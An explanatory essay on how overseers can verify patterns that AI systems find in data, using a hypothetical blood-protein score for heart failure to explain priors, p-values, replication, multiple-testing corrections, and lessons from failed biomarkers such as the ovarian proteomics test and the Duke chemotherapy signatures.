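# How to verify patterns found by AI when humans cannot check the reasoning

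## What the overseer has to decide

AI systems can find patterns in data through reasoning that nobody can retrace. Verifying such a pattern means gathering evidence that it is real without relying on that reasoning. Most of the methods for doing this are older than modern AI, because statisticians, epidemiologists and drug regulators needed to guard against their own mistaken discoveries. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that machine learning generates hypotheses much faster and in far greater numbers than older methods did, and that without reliable verification the surplus of hypotheses could hold science back.

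Blood tests illustrate the problem. *Plasma Proteomics for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease* (Royer, Björnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one commercial platform measures up to 5,400 proteins in a blood sample, which makes about 14.6 million pairs before anyone considers larger combinations. UK Biobank, a British study that enrolled 502,536 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, has protein measurements for about 53,000 of them, along with their later medical records. *Proteomic risk scores for predicting common diseases* reports linear and neural-network scores for 27 diseases, built from these data. *Heart Meets Brain* describes CardiOmicScore, a deep-learning system that uses 2,920 proteins and 168 metabolites (small molecules that the body makes or breaks down) to predict heart disease up to 15 years ahead. Howerton (2026) reported in Science News that AI has also helped researchers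 develop an experimental blood test for overlapping dementias.

Suppose an AI system analyses the records of a large cohort, a group of people whom researchers follow over time. It reports that a score based on 40 blood proteins predicts who will develop heart failure within ten years. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers computes the score. The system's explanation is that the proteins reflect early stiffening of the heart muscle. Cardiologists recognise a dozen of the proteins but don't know why the others matter. A hospital must decide whether to accept the claim.

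In this case, the hospital is the overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to accept an AI system's claim. The pattern is the claimed link between the proteins and heart failure. The link is an artifact if it comes from chance, the analysis or how researchers collected the data.

### Four questions inside one claim

"These proteins predict heart failure" can mean four different things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the rest.

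The least demanding reading is that the pattern exists beyond the dataset where the system found it. If researchers drew more people from the same population and measured them in the same way, the score would still separate future patients from everyone else. A flexible model can fail even this test, because with thousands of proteins to choose from, it can nearly always find a combination that fits chance features of one sample.

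The overseer must separately decide whether the pattern holds in other places and times, such as at a hospital in Lagos or in 2036. *Clinical subgroup-stratified plasma proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for myocardial infarction* presents a protein model for predicting heart attacks and acknowledges that it leaves this question open. The researchers tested the model on held-out data, meaning data kept out of every step of discovery and used only to test the finished claim. But those data, like the training data, came from UK Biobank, whose participants are mostly white British. The test is decent evidence that the pattern exists outside the training sample, but weak evidence that it holds for patients in Lagos.

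The overseer also has to decide whether changing the feature would change the outcome. A weakening heart might release a protein into the blood years before the first symptom. That protein could predict heart failure in every country, but a drug that removed it might not help patients.

The prediction can also be right while the stated explanation is wrong. For example, the 40 proteins might track declining kidney function, which often accompanies heart decline, rather than stiffening muscle.

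How much of this someone needs to know depends on how they want to use the pattern. To choose which patients get an ultrasound scan, the hospital needs to know that the pattern is real and holds among its own patients, but it doesn't yet need to know the cause or the explanation. A company that wants to make a drug against one of the proteins needs the causal claim to be true. The explanation matters most when someone wants to apply the pattern to an untested case, because a correct account of the mechanism is then the main reason to expect the pattern to hold.

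### Claims that carry their own check

In some fields an overseer can accept a result without following the reasoning. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the mathematics was not new. According to Anthropic's technical account, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take a person about 150 days.

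Nobody had to do that. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was already running a human project to formalize the theorem. He compiled the code and ran a comparator, a program that confirms that the theorem in the file is the one people meant. He reported in the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

People still have to judge the statement of the theorem, the axioms and the checker itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsense proof of the same theorem. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string where the compiled code gave the whole string, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The core of the checker was sound, and anyone who printed the fake proof's list of axioms would have seen an extra one that amounts to trusting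 the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A claim about a historical fact can be checked in much the same way. Many digital signatures rely on elliptic curves that a US standard fixed in 2000, and each curve depends on a "seed", a number 160 bits long. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without justification, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence about a pay raise and then forgotten the wording.

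In October 2026 an Anthropic team using Claude found that the story was wrong. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, tested this by writing a separate version of the procedure, as he explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The published seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate when the generator starts from the timestamp for 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and its output is split into 20-byte candidates.

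Chance cannot plausibly explain the match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying some 7,000 candidates for each second means testing roughly 4 × 10¹¹ numbers. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the probability of finding a given seed by accident is around 3 in 10³⁷, and the procedure regenerates all five of the standard's curves of this type. This evidence does not depend on how Claude came up with the idea. The explanation is still incomplete, because about half of the valid seeds that the procedure produces were never published, and Valsorda could not find a good reason why.

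The heart-failure score has nothing comparable. The hospital can rerun the network and get the same scores, but this confirms only the arithmetic. It doesn't test the claim, which is about people whose hearts have not failed yet. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay on using AI to help make AI safe, credits the good record of the sciences to formal methods, such as mathematical proof, and to constant contact with experiments that can count against a hypothesis. Testing a claim about blood depends almost entirely on experiments, which are slow and require patients.

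### When reading the reasoning does not help

Asking for the reasoning is still the natural first step, and it has worked before. Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to close it, and a former student helped him at the end. The reviewer could find the gap because the two had similar training and used the same concepts.

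Matthew Carter asks in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) what happens when that common ground is missing. The "legibility problem" is the risk that scientific knowledge from AI systems becomes incompatible with human understanding, because its concepts do not map onto human ones or because the systems write for one another. Carter distinguishes this from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers could understand how a network works and still not understand its findings.

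Carter uses chess as a model, where grandmasters trust engines whose moves they cannot explain, because the engines plainly play better than they do. That trust rests on results. A chess game ends within hours and nobody disputes who won, but a ten-year prediction of heart failure takes ten years to check.

Carter's other example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years although its mechanism is still only partly understood. Carter stresses that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, and argues that discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be deployed. But the example seems to support the opposite conclusion, because doctors can prescribe metformin on the strength of trials. People need to be able to understand the claim and its test (which drug, which patients, what outcome) much more than the mechanism.

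There may be no reasoning to read behind the heart-failure score. A cardiologist could inspect every multiplication in the network and find none of them meaningful. The paragraph about stiffening heart muscle is readable, but a fluent system could have written an equally good one about 40 other proteins.

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the product, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever made the product. To judge a string theory textbook, one can work through the physics or look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two without anyone noticing. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same detail would be very weak evidence that the alibi was true.

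AI can also help with the judging. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people could not judge unaided, such as splitting a hard evaluation into small pieces or having AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Nobody knows the limits of these methods. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could assess a new piece of string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

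Testing a claim on new data checks the output rather than the process, and it has the large advantage that the tester does not have to understand the output. But the process still matters. A score that passed its test after a million others had failed deserves far less trust than one that passed when it was the only score tried, though the two can look identical. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a record of how the system arrived at the score.

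### The statistical terms, in one worked example

Suppose the hospital finds 200 people whose data the AI system never had, of whom 100 later developed heart failure and 100 did not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the score is either high or low. It is high for 60 of the 100 who developed heart failure and 40 of the 100 who did not, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the score had nothing to do with the disease. Here it is about 0.005. People often mistake it for the probability that the pattern is false.

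The 95% confidence interval, a range for the true gap, runs from about 6 to 34 points. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the ranges computed this way would contain the true gap. So the hospital has fair evidence of a gap but only a vague idea of its size.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the true gap is 20 points, a test with 100 people in each group gets a p-value below the customary 0.05 about 81% of the time. With 25 people in each group, the power drops to about 29%, so a failed test would be weak evidence against the pattern.

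AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 200 people form 10,000 pairs of one patient and one non-patient. The flag orders 3,600 of them correctly, gets 1,600 backwards and ties on 4,800. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

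None of these numbers measures usefulness. If 2% of the wider population develops heart failure, a high flag with this accuracy raises a person's estimated risk to about 3%. A test can have a p-value of 0.005 even if few doctors would bother to order it.

*Systematic analyses uncover plasma proteins linked to incident cardiovascular diseases* compared a model using 257 blood proteins with SCORE2, an established risk score that uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the protein model had an AUROC of 0.779 (interval 0.765 to 0.793) against 0.707 (0.692 to 0.721) for SCORE2, with a p-value below 0.001. In 1,000 random pairs of one person who developed the condition and one who did not, the protein model would rank about 779 pairs correctly and SCORE2 about 707. For cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, the protein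 model's AUROC was 0.759, but its interval, 0.697 to 0.814, was about four times as wide as the one for atrial fibrillation.

The timing of a test matters as well as its arithmetic. Preregistration is a dated, public record of the claim and its analysis plan, made before anyone knows the outcomes. The hospital's preregistration would specify the exact network, the cut-off for "high", the kind of patient and the result that would count as success. A prospective test uses outcomes that occur after the claim is final. The test on 200 people was not prospective, because everyone in it had already developed heart failure or stayed free of it. To run a prospective test, the hospital would have to score healthy people now, leave the model unchanged, and wait until 2036 to count the heart failure cases.

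Ten years is a long wait, so the overseer does the quicker checks first. The first is how often similar claims about biomarkers (measurable biological features used to detect a disease or predict its course) have held up in the past, because the overseer needs that record as well as the p-value to estimate how likely the pattern is to be real. The overseer then checks how much searching led to the claim and what artifacts the data may contain. A claim that survives is worth replicating, first on held-out data and then in independent cohorts. After that, it is worth preregistering for a test on future cases, with an intervention if the claim is causal. The overseer considers the explanation only after checking the pattern, since there is little point in explaining an artifact. This order assumes that the overseer has time to test each claim and that some outcome will eventually settle it.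 But AI systems can produce more claims than anyone can test, and some of those claims concern what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information, which no available outcome can check.

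## Learning from the record of biomarker and genomic discoveries

A p-value of 0.005 can be good or poor support for a claim, depending on how likely the claim was to begin with. So before the hospital weighs the evidence for its heart-failure score, it needs a starting probability, or prior. It can estimate one from how similar claims have fared. Genetics has the most useful record, because geneticists published hundreds of links between genes and diseases, found that most did not hold up, and then changed how they worked.

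### Candidate genes

Until about 2007, researchers looking for the genes behind a common disease usually started by picking a "candidate gene" whose function seemed relevant. For depression, this might be the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. The researchers then compared how often one variant of the gene occurred in a few hundred patients and a few hundred healthy people. If the p-value was below 0.05, they reported an association.

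*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) counted more than 600 reported genetic associations. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only 6 of those replicated consistently, meaning that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive (Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin, 2010, *Genetics in psychiatry*).

Well over half of the other 160 were found again at least once, but that is weak evidence that they were real. If ten groups test an association that doesn't exist, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a p-value below 0.05. Still, some of these associations were probably real. Buxbaum and colleagues describe a later analysis that pooled 301 studies of 25 associations and found support for 8. The effects were small. The odds ratio (the odds of disease with the variant divided by the odds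 without it) was almost always below 1.5 and typically below 1.25. Detecting a ratio near 1.5 takes at least 500 patients and 500 controls, and a ratio near 1.1 takes roughly ten times as many.

Depression research went on this way for a long time. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes and pooled the results for 26 of them, of which 7 reached a p-value below 0.05. Many of the samples were far too small. The pooled data on one serotonin-receptor variant came from 768 patients and 959 other people, which gave a power of 6.2%. Reaching 80% would have required a sample of about 56,000.

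*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression, using preregistered analyses and samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence linking any of them to depression, and as a set they were no more strongly associated with it than other genes. Matthew Keller, the senior author, says in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants that each have a tiny effect.

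The serotonin transporter gene was among the 18. A pooled analysis of 39 studies had supported it, with a p-value of 0.007. But pooling only gives a precise average of the available studies. If researchers mostly published their positive results, the average is wrong no matter how many studies go into it.

Nearly all of these genes also came with a sensible biological rationale. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, still describes many candidate-gene findings as biologically plausible, but says that any single common variant is unlikely to have a large, reproducible effect. Rationales are easy to come up with in this field because, as Buxbaum and colleagues point out, one can build a story about a psychiatric condition just from the fact that a gene is active in the brain.

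### What repaired the field

In a genome-wide association study, researchers measure hundreds of thousands of variants or more across the genome and test every one for a link with a disease, without first guessing which ones matter. With roughly a million independent common variants to test, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false associations per study. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 in 100 million (5 × 10⁻⁸), which became the standard threshold.

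The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British group that published one of the first large studies in 2007, gave a different argument for a strict threshold. It supposed that a genome with a million distinct regions might hold ten detectable genes for a disease, so the odds against any particular region are about 100,000 to 1. If the study has a power of 0.5, a region that passes a significance threshold of 5 in 10 million has odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a true association. The argument depends on how rare true associations are, so it would apply even to someone who tested only one region.

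A strict threshold is useful only with large samples, because small studies rarely pass it. Genome-wide studies therefore needed thousands of patients, so research groups had to share data. Larger samples also reduce the "winner's curse", the tendency of first reports to overstate an effect because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to pass the threshold.

The field also began to insist on replication. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (2008) describes guidance that a working group of two US research institutes published in 2007, and reports that reviewers commonly asked whether a study included a replication. Buxbaum and colleagues emphasize that the replication should be independent. Splitting one sample in half may not be enough, because both halves can share the same errors in diagnosis or DNA measurement.

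Geneticists also began to treat biological sense as a bonus, although *Nature Genetics* had listed it among its criteria for a good association study in 1999. They accepted unexplained associations on the strength of the threshold, the sample and the replication. This is relevant to AI discovery because the field became more reliable while depending less on whether anyone could explain its findings.

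The results of genome-wide studies have held up much better. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* (2013) compared 206 studies of Europeans with 71 of East Asians across 28 diseases, and found that associations seen in one group often appeared in the other. In 2025, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium reported 697 associations for depression, using data from more than 680,000 patients.

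*Global Genetic Variation in Circulating 25-Hydroxyvitamin D*, a 2026 review of studies of vitamin D levels, found that only 15 of 294 reported genetic variants appeared in two or more independent studies. The other 279 may still be real associations. *Is Replication the Gold Standard* argues that even well-designed genome-wide studies will be very difficult to replicate, so one failed replication is weaker evidence against an association than it seems.

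### From a prior to a post-study probability

The post-study probability is the probability that a pattern is real given that it passed a test. It depends on the prior, the power of the test, and the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a false pattern passes. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made the calculation famous in a 2005 essay, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

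Suppose that researchers test 100,000 claims, of which 1 in 1,000 is true, with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05. Of the 100 true claims, 80 pass. Of the 99,900 false claims, 5% pass, which is 4,995. So 5,075 claims pass in all, and only 80 of them, or about 1.6%, are true. In general:

post-study probability = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

Working with odds is often easier. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. The prior odds are 1 to 999. One pass raises them to 16 to 999, and an independent replication multiplies them by 16 again, which gives a probability of about 20%. A second replication raises it to about 80%. At the genome-wide threshold, a single pass multiplies the prior odds by 16 million, which raises the probability above 99.9%.

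| Evidence (power 0.8 in each test) | Prior 1 in 10 | Prior 1 in 100 | Prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result at 0.05 | 64% | 14% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Plus one independent replication | 97% | 72% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Plus two independent replications | 99.8% | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| One result at 5 in 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

These figures count a replication as a success even if its effect is in the opposite direction from the original. If an overseer requires the same direction, the replication's false-positive rate halves and the 20% rises to about 34%.

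Tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 5 in 100 million while keeping the power at 0.8 takes only about five times as many people. If researchers instead split those people among five separate studies, each with a threshold of 0.05, a true pattern would pass all five only about a third of the time. Separate studies are still useful because different teams and laboratories make different mistakes.

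The 6 in 166 associations that replicated consistently, or the 8 in 25 that survived pooling, had already passed a first test, so these rates are closer to post-study probabilities than to priors. Working backwards with the factor of 16 gives a prior of about 1 in 430 for the lower rate and 1 in 35 for the higher one. Both priors are rough, because the original studies had much less power than 0.8, which would make the implied priors higher, and because researchers tended to follow up the associations that interested them. An overseer who starts from a survival rate instead should not count the discovery result again.

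These calculations assume unbiased tests, in which a false pattern passes only by chance and at the stated rate. Suppose instead that a flaw in the data lets 1 in 1,000 false claims pass at any threshold. About 100 of the 99,900 false claims then pass along with the 80 true ones, and the post-study probability at the genome-wide threshold falls from above 99.9% to about 44%. A replication that shares the flaw does not raise that probability.

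### Three failed biomarkers

#### The ovarian-cancer protein test

Ovarian cancer often kills because doctors find it late. In 2002 a US government team led by Emanuel Petricoin published a blood test in *The Lancet* that seemed able to find it early. A mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, turned each blood sample into 15,154 readings. A search program looked for combinations of 5 to 20 readings that separated women with cancer from healthy women. The team trained the program on 50 cancer samples and 50 healthy samples, then tested it on 50 more of each. The program classified all 50 cancer samples and 47 of the 50 healthy samples correctly, though nobody knew which proteins produced the pattern.

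The team put the data online, along with data from two further experiments. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, looked for readings that separated cancers from healthy samples in all three experiments and found none. The five readings reported for the second experiment did not separate the two groups in the third, though both experiments used the same kind of chip to capture the proteins.

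Then they found that the third experiment was too easy. Two readings were enough to classify all 253 samples perfectly, and one of these was at a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.79, where the machine records only noise and no biological difference could appear. The most likely explanation was that the laboratory had handled the cancer and healthy samples differently, in which case a program could separate them without detecting anything about cancer.

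The first experiment had a problem too. The original paper reported that the operators had processed all the samples in mixed order without knowing which was which. But the data from the 16 women with benign disease looked like data from the chip used in the second experiment, which suggested that the procedure had changed partway through.

The original team disputed this, saying that it had mixed the samples at random and that another group had found 18 readings, chosen in the second experiment, that perfectly separated cancer samples from healthy ones in the third. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, answered that 18 readings picked at random did nearly as well, so the result proved nothing. Also, 13 of the 18 chosen readings were higher in women with cancer in one experiment but higher in healthy women in the other. By then, the original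 team's own website stated that the samples in the third experiment "were not randomized". In a later experiment with a better instrument, the laboratory ran every healthy sample before any of the cancer samples, and the machine broke down partway through.

Baggerly, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Signal in noise*, concluded that the method, properly applied, did not classify the data accurately. The test, by then called OvaCheck, never reached clinical use. The test's design had been respectable, with a fair number of samples and a held-out half, and Baggerly and colleagues admit that they would probably have supported publishing the first dataset. But the held-out half came from the same laboratory run as the training half, so it gave no protection against artifacts of that run. Baggerly and colleagues also argue that a "black box" test like this one depends entirely on reproducibility,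 because no mechanism backs up its diagnosis. The heart-failure score depends on reproducibility for the same reason.

#### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy drug would work. They took laboratory cancer cell lines whose response to each drug was known, found genes whose activity differed between sensitive and resistant lines, and applied the resulting "signatures" to patients. Three clinical trials later used tests of this kind to choose patients' treatment.

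Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston also wanted to use the method and asked the statisticians there to look into it. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who had worked on the ovarian test, could not reproduce the results. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), an official US inquiry into such tests, found that outsiders lacked full access to the data and code, and that the published descriptions were unclear and in places contradictory.

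So the two statisticians worked backwards, trying to guess which mistakes would turn the available data into the published results. In 2009 they reported that some gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the right one. For some drugs the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" appeared to be reversed, so patients could have been given the drug least likely to help them. Some test samples appeared more than once, occasionally with conflicting labels.

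Duke suspended the trials, commissioned an outside review, and restarted them in early 2010. That July, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the tests (*Introduction*, Institute of Medicine report, 2012). Reporters discovered that Potti had falsely claimed a Rhodes scholarship. Duke closed the trials for good later that year, the journal retracted the paper in 2011, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data.

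This case involved ordinary mistakes as well as fraud. The statisticians found spreadsheet errors first, and someone who checked only the p-values would miss either kind of problem.

#### The cancer microbiome

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that many kinds of tumour carry distinctive microbes. They searched DNA and RNA sequences from more than 10,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, for fragments that matched microbial genomes. Machine-learning models trained on counts of these fragments could distinguish 33 types of cancer, often with near-perfect accuracy, and seemed to work on blood as well.

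Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the raw sequences in 2023 and found two errors. Tumour samples consist mostly of human DNA, and the original filtering had left some of it in. The reference library of microbial genomes also contained human DNA that had contaminated it years before. Human fragments therefore matched genomes labelled as bacterial, which made the bacterial counts far too high.

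The second error explained the models' accuracy. The original team had transformed the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres, but the transformation gave each cancer type its own characteristic values, even for microbes with no matching fragments. The models had learned to identify cancer types from these artificial values. One model's most important feature was a virus known from shrimp, whose raw count was zero in almost every sample.

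Poore, Knight and colleagues defended their conclusions and published a reanalysis with different methods. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. Tumours may still contain microbes, but the 2020 models are not evidence that they do. Testing the models on held-out patients from the same collection could not reveal the problem, because the transformation had already altered every patient's data.

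### How often biomarkers pass an outside test

Three bad cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are. The broadest source on rates is *Biomarker discovery studies for patient stratification using machine learning analysis* (Glaab, Rauschenberger and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 352 articles on "omics" signatures. These signatures combine measurements of many molecules of one kind, such as proteins or gene activity. Of the primary studies, 78% tested their signature only within the cohort they had used to find it, 12% tested it both there and in an independent cohort, and 10% tested it only in an independent cohort.

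The full literature is probably worse than the studies in the review, because the review set minimum standards. The reviewers read 856 articles in full and excluded 43% for inadequate sample sizes and 12% for not describing the validation properly. They also describe 13 signatures that became approved tests, some of which later succeeded in trials.

In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) assessed 264 studies that applied machine learning to voice recordings, handwriting, brain scans, blood and other data to diagnose Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies (7.6%) tested their model on a different cohort, site or dataset. External performance was lower than internal performance in eight of ten comparisons. The sample favoured highly cited papers, so the percentages don't describe the whole field.

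A further problem with the 95.3% figure is that most of these models learned from clinical diagnoses, and even specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80–84% of the time. A model that agrees with the doctors in 95% of cases has learned to reproduce their diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

Rates of external validation vary widely by disease. Mohamadi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications*, found external validation in 12 of 75 studies of one type of machine-learning model, and rated 72 of the 75 at high risk of bias. For type 2 diabetes, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026) found it in 11 of 47 studies. For stroke, *Machine Learning for Predicting Stroke Risk Stratification Using Multiomics Data* (2026) found a rate of about half.

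The number of validated findings also depends on how validation is defined. *Omics-based biomarkers of immune-related organ toxicities associated with immune checkpoint inhibitors* (2026) covers 86 studies of blood and tissue markers for the side effects of a class of cancer drugs. Of these, 16 checked a finding in an independent cohort, but only 2 of the 16 tested a complete signature that researchers had fixed beforehand. The other 14 replicated one or more individual markers, which is easier.

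These percentages show that an overseer who receives a new AI-found biomarker will usually have no outside test to look at. They don't measure how many biomarkers are real, because some that lack external validation are. Performance also doesn't always collapse in a new cohort. *AI-Derived Blood Biomarkers for Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) found that models with external validation caught 74% of cancers, against 90% for models without it, but correctly cleared 94% of women who did not have cancer, against 89%. That could partly reflect a different choice of cut-off. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) reports that only a limited number of AI-derived biomarkers have reached regulatory approval and routine use.

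Another measure of reliability is whether two studies of the same disease pick the same markers. They usually don't. Liat Ein-Dor, Or Zuk and Eytan Domany estimated in 2006 that breast-cancer studies would each need several thousand patients before two lists of predictive genes typically overlapped by half. Studies at the time had about a hundred. Even the approved breast-cancer tests share few genes. Glaab and colleagues note that MammaPrint, which uses 70 genes, has three in common with Prosigna and one with Oncotype DX.

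Yet MammaPrint and Prosigna give broadly equivalent information about a patient's risk. Many genes rise and fall together in a tumour, so different lists can carry the same signal, and even randomly chosen genes can predict risk surprisingly well. The 40-protein score could therefore be a sound prediction for the hospital even if the choice of proteins is close to arbitrary. A company looking for a drug target among those proteins should start from a much lower prior than the hospital does.

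### Which era AI discovery resembles

AI biomarker research resembles the candidate-gene era in several ways. Many studies are small, most use a single dataset, and analysts can choose among many models and outcomes. Diaz-Uriarte, Gómez de Lope and colleagues (2022), in *Ten quick tips for biomarker discovery and validation analyses using machine learning*, warn that a deep neural network trained on a few hundred patients, with many measurements for each, will probably fit noise. Nearly every claim also comes with a plausible explanation. This may be a bigger problem with AI, because candidate-gene researchers at least chose the gene before they saw the result.

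In other ways, AI-driven discovery resembles the later era of genome-wide studies. An AI system can test every protein without favouring well-known ones, as a genome-wide study tests every variant. Researchers can also use large shared cohorts such as UK Biobank. Software can log every analysis it runs, which candidate-gene researchers almost never did.

But the genome-wide threshold is hard to apply to patterns found by AI. Geneticists could agree on one threshold because they all ran the same simple test on roughly the same million variants. An AI system that can combine thousands of proteins in any way has no fixed number of tests. Inherited variants are also set at conception, so a disease cannot change them, but it can easily change the proteins in the blood, as can a meal or a week of storage at the wrong temperature. Applying a genome-wide threshold to protein data would address chance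 findings but not the flaws that made the ovarian test fail.

Researchers also dispute how bad the general record is, and some reject the idea of a "replication crisis" across science. Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated in 2014, from p-values in the abstracts of five leading medical and epidemiology journals, that only about 14% of the reported findings were false. Ioannidis and others objected to the method, partly because abstracts report a selected set of p-values. Daniele Fanelli argued in 2018 that bias and misconduct exist but do not distort most of the literature, and that talk of a crisis is misleading. The philosopher Alexander Bird argues that in a field where most tested hypotheses are false, many published results will fail to replicate even if everyone behaves well.

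Bird's argument is the post-study calculation in another form. It seems right but incomplete, because it does not explain the ovarian, Duke or microbiome results, where the tests themselves were faulty. Bird's argument implies that a low survival rate for findings in one field is no reason to distrust another field with better priors. The journals Jager and Leek studied publish many large trials of treatments that had already shown promise, so their 14% estimate is a poor guide to the reliability of a protein score found through an open-ended search.

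The hospital still has to choose which record to base its prior on. If it used the record of candidate genes, the heart-failure score would start with a prior of a few per cent. If it used other protein scores from UK Biobank, several of which predicted heart disease in held-out participants, the prior would be much higher, at least for the claim that the pattern exists in that population. The protein scores are the closer comparison, but that record includes only scores that someone chose to publish. After two independent replications, a prior of 1 in 10 gives a post-study probability of 99.8% and a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives 80%, so the choice matters less as clean evidence accumulates.

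## Finding out how much searching lies behind the pattern

The post-study calculation treats a result as the outcome of a single test, but an AI system rarely runs just one. Suppose the developers of the heart-failure score tested 1,000 worthless candidate scores on the hospital's 200 people and showed the hospital only the best one. About five would reach a p-value of 0.005 or less by luck, and the chance that at least one would is above 99%.

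The search size is the number of hypotheses, features and analyses that someone tried before reporting one. An overseer who knows this number can correct for it with fairly simple arithmetic, but often nobody has counted.

### Correcting for 2,000 tests

Suppose an agent uses a cohort's records to test 2,000 hypotheses overnight, each linking one protein to one disease. If 40 of the hypotheses are true and each test has a power of 0.8 at the usual threshold of 0.05, we would expect 32 of the true hypotheses to pass, along with 98 of the 1,960 false ones. About three quarters of the agent's findings would then be wrong, even though every test was sound.

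The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less, no matter how the tests depend on one another. Geneticists set their genome-wide threshold in the same way. With the same number of patients, the stricter threshold lowers each test's power (its chance of detecting a true pattern) to about 8%, so the agent finds only about 3 of the 40 true patterns.

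A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false patterns among the findings. In the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the agent sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit that grows with its rank. For a rate of 10%, the limit is rank × 0.10 / 2,000, which is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value and 0.0006 for the twelfth. The agent finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value. Here it would report about 12 patterns, about one of them false.

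| Rule | Threshold | True patterns found, on average (of 40) | False patterns found, on average (of 1,960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 32 | 98 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | about 0.0006 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000025 | 3.1 | 0.05 |

The 10% applies to the whole list, which makes it easy to abuse. Suppose the agent also tests 500 associations already known to be true. These raise the limits for everything else, and the procedure now lets through about 45 false patterns along with 28 true new ones. False patterns are still less than 10% of the whole list, but they are most of the new findings.

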